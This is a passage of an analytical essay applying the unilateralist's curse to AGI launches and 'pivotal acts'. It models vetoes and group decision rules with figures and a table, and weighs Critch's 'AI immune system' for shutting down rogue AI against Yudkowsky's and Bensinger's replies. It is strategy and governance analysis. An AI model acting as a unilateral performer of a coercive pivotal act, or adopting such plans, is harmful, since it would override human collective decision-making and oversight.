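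A performer who defers in the same way also arrives at a default risk of 10 percent, though its case for acting assumed 90. Even if it kept its own estimate that the act has a 10 percent chance of disaster, acting would be no safer than not acting. On current surveys, deferring in belief restrains the performer more than the builder, because most experts expect AI to do good overall and few expect near-certain doom. The performer can reply that the experts are wrong about alignment, but then it is no longer deferring on the estimate that matters most to its case.

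A builder cannot claim to have complied in action just because its launch was legal. The law also seems to favour the builder, since it forbids destroying other people's hardware and, in many places, allows developing AGI. But Bostrom and colleagues tell actors to defer to existing institutions only if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. Where the law lets several builders launch whenever they like, all of them could obey it and the most optimistic would still decide for everyone.

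Private knowledge is a valid reason not to defer, but only on the questions it covers. A laboratory that has tested its AI for a year knows things about it that outsiders don't, so they are not its peers on those questions. A builder can share this knowledge by letting independent testers examine the AI before launch, and then find out whether they agree. A project planning a pivotal act could let testers examine its AI too, but to have them judge the act it would also have to show them the plan, and any one of them could warn the targets.

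## Stopping others, vetoes and group decisions

Deferring to other people can give too much power to whoever objects. A project that dropped every plan that any well-informed critic disliked would drop some good ones, and it would lose more of them as it consulted more critics.

### When anyone can block

Bostrom and colleagues use a Norse myth to introduce spoilers, who can each block an initiative alone. The goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he had to stay. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes simply serve national interests, but some may reflect an honest opinion about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing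 that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

Spoilers reverse the mathematics of the curse. If errors are symmetric, one actor accepts a good initiative with probability F(V\*), and all N accept it with probability F(V\*)^N. The chance that somebody blocks it is therefore

1 − F(V\*)^N

If any of five actors can veto an initiative with a V\* of +1, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of five goes ahead with an initiative worth −1. The most pessimistic actor decides, and on average underestimates the initiative's value by 1.16 standard deviations.

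A spoiler can correct for this by asking what the initiative is worth given that everyone else would allow it. With five actors and a prior mean of 0, the spoiler should block only if its estimate is below −1.13.

States may be able to block an AGI project by force. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider what would happen if superintelligence were expected to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rival states would then see a project to build it as a threat to their survival and might attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. If several states could do this, the most alarmed of them would decide whether the project survived.

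### A pivotal act as both initiative and block

A pivotal act is an initiative that nobody else has approved, and it blocks everyone else's projects. Its value depends on how well the act would go and on how badly the rivals' launches would have gone. The people running a project can therefore overestimate the act's value by being too optimistic about their own plan or too pessimistic about their rivals.

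Suppose that five projects each estimate the value of their own plan and of their rivals' projects, and that the errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The project with the most favourable estimate of a pivotal act will on average overrate its own plan by 0.82 standard deviations and underrate its rivals' projects by the same amount. General optimism about AI would not produce this combination, because it would also raise the project's opinion of its rivals. The selection favours projects that trust themselves and distrust others, the two beliefs behind Tan's saviour premium.

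If the same projects can either launch an AGI or block all launches, some may well try to launch while others try to block. Suppose each of the five wants to launch if it thinks a launch would do good and to block launches if it thinks one would do harm. When a launch's true value is zero, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one project wants to launch and at least one wants to block. Even when the true value is −1 or +1, the chance is 58 percent. The outcome then depends on which project moves first, and that project won't necessarily have the best judgement.

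### Comparing decision rules

The table compares ways five actors could decide on an initiative, assuming their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The bad initiative has a true value of −1 and the good one +1. The last column gives the average gain per initiative if both kinds are equally common. A group that never made a mistake would gain 0.50.

| Rule | Bad initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead | Average gain |
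|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| One designated actor decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 82% | 0.41 |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

Unanimity almost eliminates bad initiatives, but it also blocks more than half of the good ones. Its average gain is exactly the same as when anyone may act, because the two rules are symmetric. The outcome depends on the lowest estimate under unanimity and on the highest when anyone may act.

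Unanimity makes more sense if the harm from a bad initiative would far exceed the benefit from a good one, but requiring four votes out of five works better until the harm is about 150 times the benefit. Someone who thinks a bad launch would deprive humanity of its whole future might accept a ratio like that, and could reasonably want every builder to have a veto.

Requiring unanimity for a pivotal act is risky. If the default is catastrophe, blocking a good act would allow that catastrophe to happen. Unanimity would also give a vote to the builders the act is meant to stop, so a single reckless builder could veto it.

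A majority vote does well because it follows the middle estimate, which one extreme opinion can't shift far. Pooling everyone's estimates does slightly better. But both depend on the errors being independent. If the five actors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a group acting on its average estimate would go ahead with the bad initiative 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. If they all made the same error, every rule based on whether estimates are above zero would do as well as one designated actor.

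Bostrom and colleagues accept that even an arbitrarily chosen decider can avoid the curse. For example, a norm could let the tallest person able to undertake an initiative decide, while everyone else holds back. The tallest person will sometimes be wrong, but is as likely to reject a good initiative as to accept a bad one, so the group no longer leans towards action. They do not recommend this norm. It gives no protection if the tallest person is a poor judge, and people are very unlikely to adopt it.

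A single decider chosen by height is better than five independent ones because height has nothing to do with a person's opinion of the initiative. Defenders of pivotal acts might argue that whoever performs the act could be that single decider, but performers appoint themselves because they think well of the act. If all five projects can act and the one that most favours the act decides, the chance of a bad act is 58 percent, compared with 16 percent for an arbitrary decider. A project chosen by lot beforehand would fit the argument much better.

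### Conformity without a procedure

Under the principle of conformity, people acting for the common good should become less likely to act or block alone. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone complied, the group would undertake neither too many initiatives nor too few. The standard is what people could expect in advance, so a bad outcome does not prove that somebody broke the principle.

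The principle doesn't specify how to comply. Bostrom and colleagues suggest holding a majority vote among those able to act, obeying the result and encouraging others to obey it. In another of their examples, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. But it had to last less than a year and mostly restrained scientists in one field. AGI builders would have to hold back for longer and give up much more, and they would have to coordinate across countries that distrust each other.

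National laws may not be enough either. If each country makes its own rules for an initiative that affects the whole world, the curse operates among countries instead of companies, because the country that rates the initiative most highly is the most likely to allow it.

When no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor imagine one and go ahead only if it judges that most of those able to undertake the initiative would vote for it. This works if people predict each other's opinions well, but they tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. An actor who assumes that everyone agrees with it will do what it would have done anyway.

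Even small errors of prediction matter, because each actor holds its own imaginary vote. Suppose each of the five misjudges the majority one time in ten. If they follow the rule literally, even those who dislike the initiative will go ahead when they think most of the others want it. A bad initiative then goes ahead 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent after a real vote. If an actor must also favour the initiative to go ahead, the figure falls to 10 percent.

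The imaginary vote among those able to act favours the AGI builder over the project considering a pivotal act. A builder with four rivals all eager to launch will conclude that a majority favours launching, while a project considering a pivotal act will conclude that its rivals would vote against losing their hardware. But the rivals would be voting for their own interests, so the result would be weak evidence about whether either step was good for the world.

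A vote among everyone the initiative affects could reverse the builder's answer. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A builder that had not met that standard could hardly expect the public to vote for its launch.

But the performer could not claim those 64 percent as supporters, because wanting developers to wait is different from wanting one company to use its AGI to destroy the others' property. If the act also required the company to develop superintelligence before anyone had shown it to be safe, the company would be doing what those people opposed.

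### Leaving the decision to many institutions

Critch argued for relying on many institutions in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that the world needs a large change and that nothing weak would bring it about. But he thinks the danger of concentrating so much power is a reason not to have a single actor do it.

His example is an "AI immune system". It would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the devices and installed them in different jurisdictions.

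Critch argues that a process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, since it would avoid the alarm and staffing problems he expects from pivotal acts. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch had left out the frightening parts. He asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked how people could be sure such a regime would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague", and he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary these plans are.

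He is right that stopping every builder will probably involve coercion, however many institutions take part. But his reply does not show that the two approaches are equally prone to mistakes. The curse concerns who judges whether coercion is justified. Five institutions are less likely to approve a harmful plan than one project deciding alone, whether approval requires all five or only three. The institutions could still do terrible things together if they shared a mistake or an interest.

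The immune system could have a spoiler problem of its own. One commenter on the post pointed out that if detection is imprecise, the system must either shut down many harmless computers or let a rogue AI go unnoticed. If 1,000 sites each independently had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 63 percent. Another commenter proposed that people review every alarm before the system acts. Local devices would also limit the damage from a false alarm, which is an advantage over a worldwide pivotal act.

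A more serious difficulty is that one country without the devices could shelter a rogue AI. If the process needs every institution to do its part, any one of them can block it. Suppose it needs five institutions, and each recognises a good plan 84 percent of the time. All five will join only 42 percent of the time. If any three are enough, the process will have the support it needs 97 percent of the time. A pivotal process therefore needs enough redundancy to succeed without everybody's consent. If a particular country is essential, the others would have to persuade, pay or force it to take part, which raises Yudkowsky's question again.

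### Giving up the option to act alone

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He feared that weak points would go unnoticed in a plan with many actors and stages, and he wanted people to look for less destructive acts. He suggested, for example, running thousands of fast computer copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AGI projects and step in locally when one became dangerous.

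He distinguishes an action that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked testing for the virus. This prevented any harm from faulty tests, but in his view the lack of testing did much more damage. Refusing to perform a pivotal act might be safe in the same narrow sense. He argues that even if there were only a 10 percent chance that such an act would be necessary, people should not give up on the future in the cases where it was.

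That is a good reason to keep pivotal acts under discussion, but it doesn't follow that each project should be free to perform one. Suppose an act is worth +1 in the 10 percent of cases where it is necessary and −1 in the other 90 percent, where it is harmful. If any of five projects may act when it estimates the act's value to be above zero, the average result is −0.42. A ban that everyone obeyed would give 0, and a majority vote would give +0.07.

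Bensinger could answer that the necessary cases matter much more, because without the act everyone dies. If they matter more than about five times as much, leaving every project free to act is better than a ban. But the vote is better than either unless they matter about 160 times as much, and a ratio that high is hard to believe if a mistaken act could also kill everyone.

His call for open discussion fits the principle of conformity fairly well, because people cannot vote sensibly on a plan that nobody will describe. An actor can argue in public that the world needs a pivotal act and still refuse to perform one without others' agreement. However, a detailed public plan would warn the targets.

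### Actors who reject the rule

A group rule binds only those who accept it, and the builder most inclined to launch has the least reason to accept it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with five nations that could each carry out the same geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and obey the result. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to abide by the vote.

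Excluding the fifth nation from the vote, however, does not stop it from going ahead alone. Suppose the project is worth −1. Without an agreement, the chance that the project goes ahead is 58 percent. If the fifth nation is no more optimistic than the others, an agreement among the other four lowers that chance to 17 percent, whether or not they let the fifth vote. But if the fifth nation is the most optimistic of the five, the chance stays at 58 percent.

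The number of holdouts would depend partly on incentives. Katzke and Futerman describe superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. If so, a way to check compliance could be enough to prevent a race. They are hopeful about such checks because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That looks doubtful for companies that develop their most advanced systems alongside the products they sell.

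Roussel and colleagues find a trust dilemma only under some conditions. When the two states are almost level in the race and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. A trailing state that keeps racing while the leader pauses is in the same position as the fifth nation, and better inspections would only confirm that it was racing. Voluntary agreements would do even worse if, as Tan assumes, the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters nobody.

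The agreement would therefore need some way to stop a holdout. If the members voted on whether to use force, the most alarmed member could not decide alone. Five members voting by majority would wrongly block a launch worth +1 about 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if any one of them could block it. The Security Council would be a poor model, because the United States and China could each veto action against its own builders. Forcing a nuclear power to stop might also start a war, even if the vote was fair and the judgement correct.

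A pivotal act makes the holdout's consent unnecessary. But whoever performs the act is also a holdout, since it goes ahead without the others' agreement. If it succeeds, it also becomes the sole judge of when anyone may launch a more powerful AGI. With one average judge instead of five, the chance of a launch worth −1 would fall from 58 percent to 16 percent, about the same as under the agreement with an average holdout.

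However, the performer may not be an average judge. If it acted because it had the most favourable opinion of its own AI, and it keeps that opinion, the chance of a bad launch stays at 58 percent, because the act would have removed only the four more cautious judges. The performer might use the time it gained to improve its tests, but the members of an agreement could do the same during a pause, if they were able to enforce one.

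So in the model, neither arrangement has a clear advantage at the start, and they differ more in what happens after a mistake. The four members of an agreement can keep inspecting the holdout, offering it money or threatening it. After a successful pivotal act, the performer's rivals have no comparable means of resisting, so correcting the performer's mistakes depends largely on its willingness to listen.

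A performer could promise to let a wider group decide about later launches. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments, which could make such a promise credible. But if the performer's own AGI had to enforce the promise, everyone else would have to trust the performer and its judgment that the AGI was safe.
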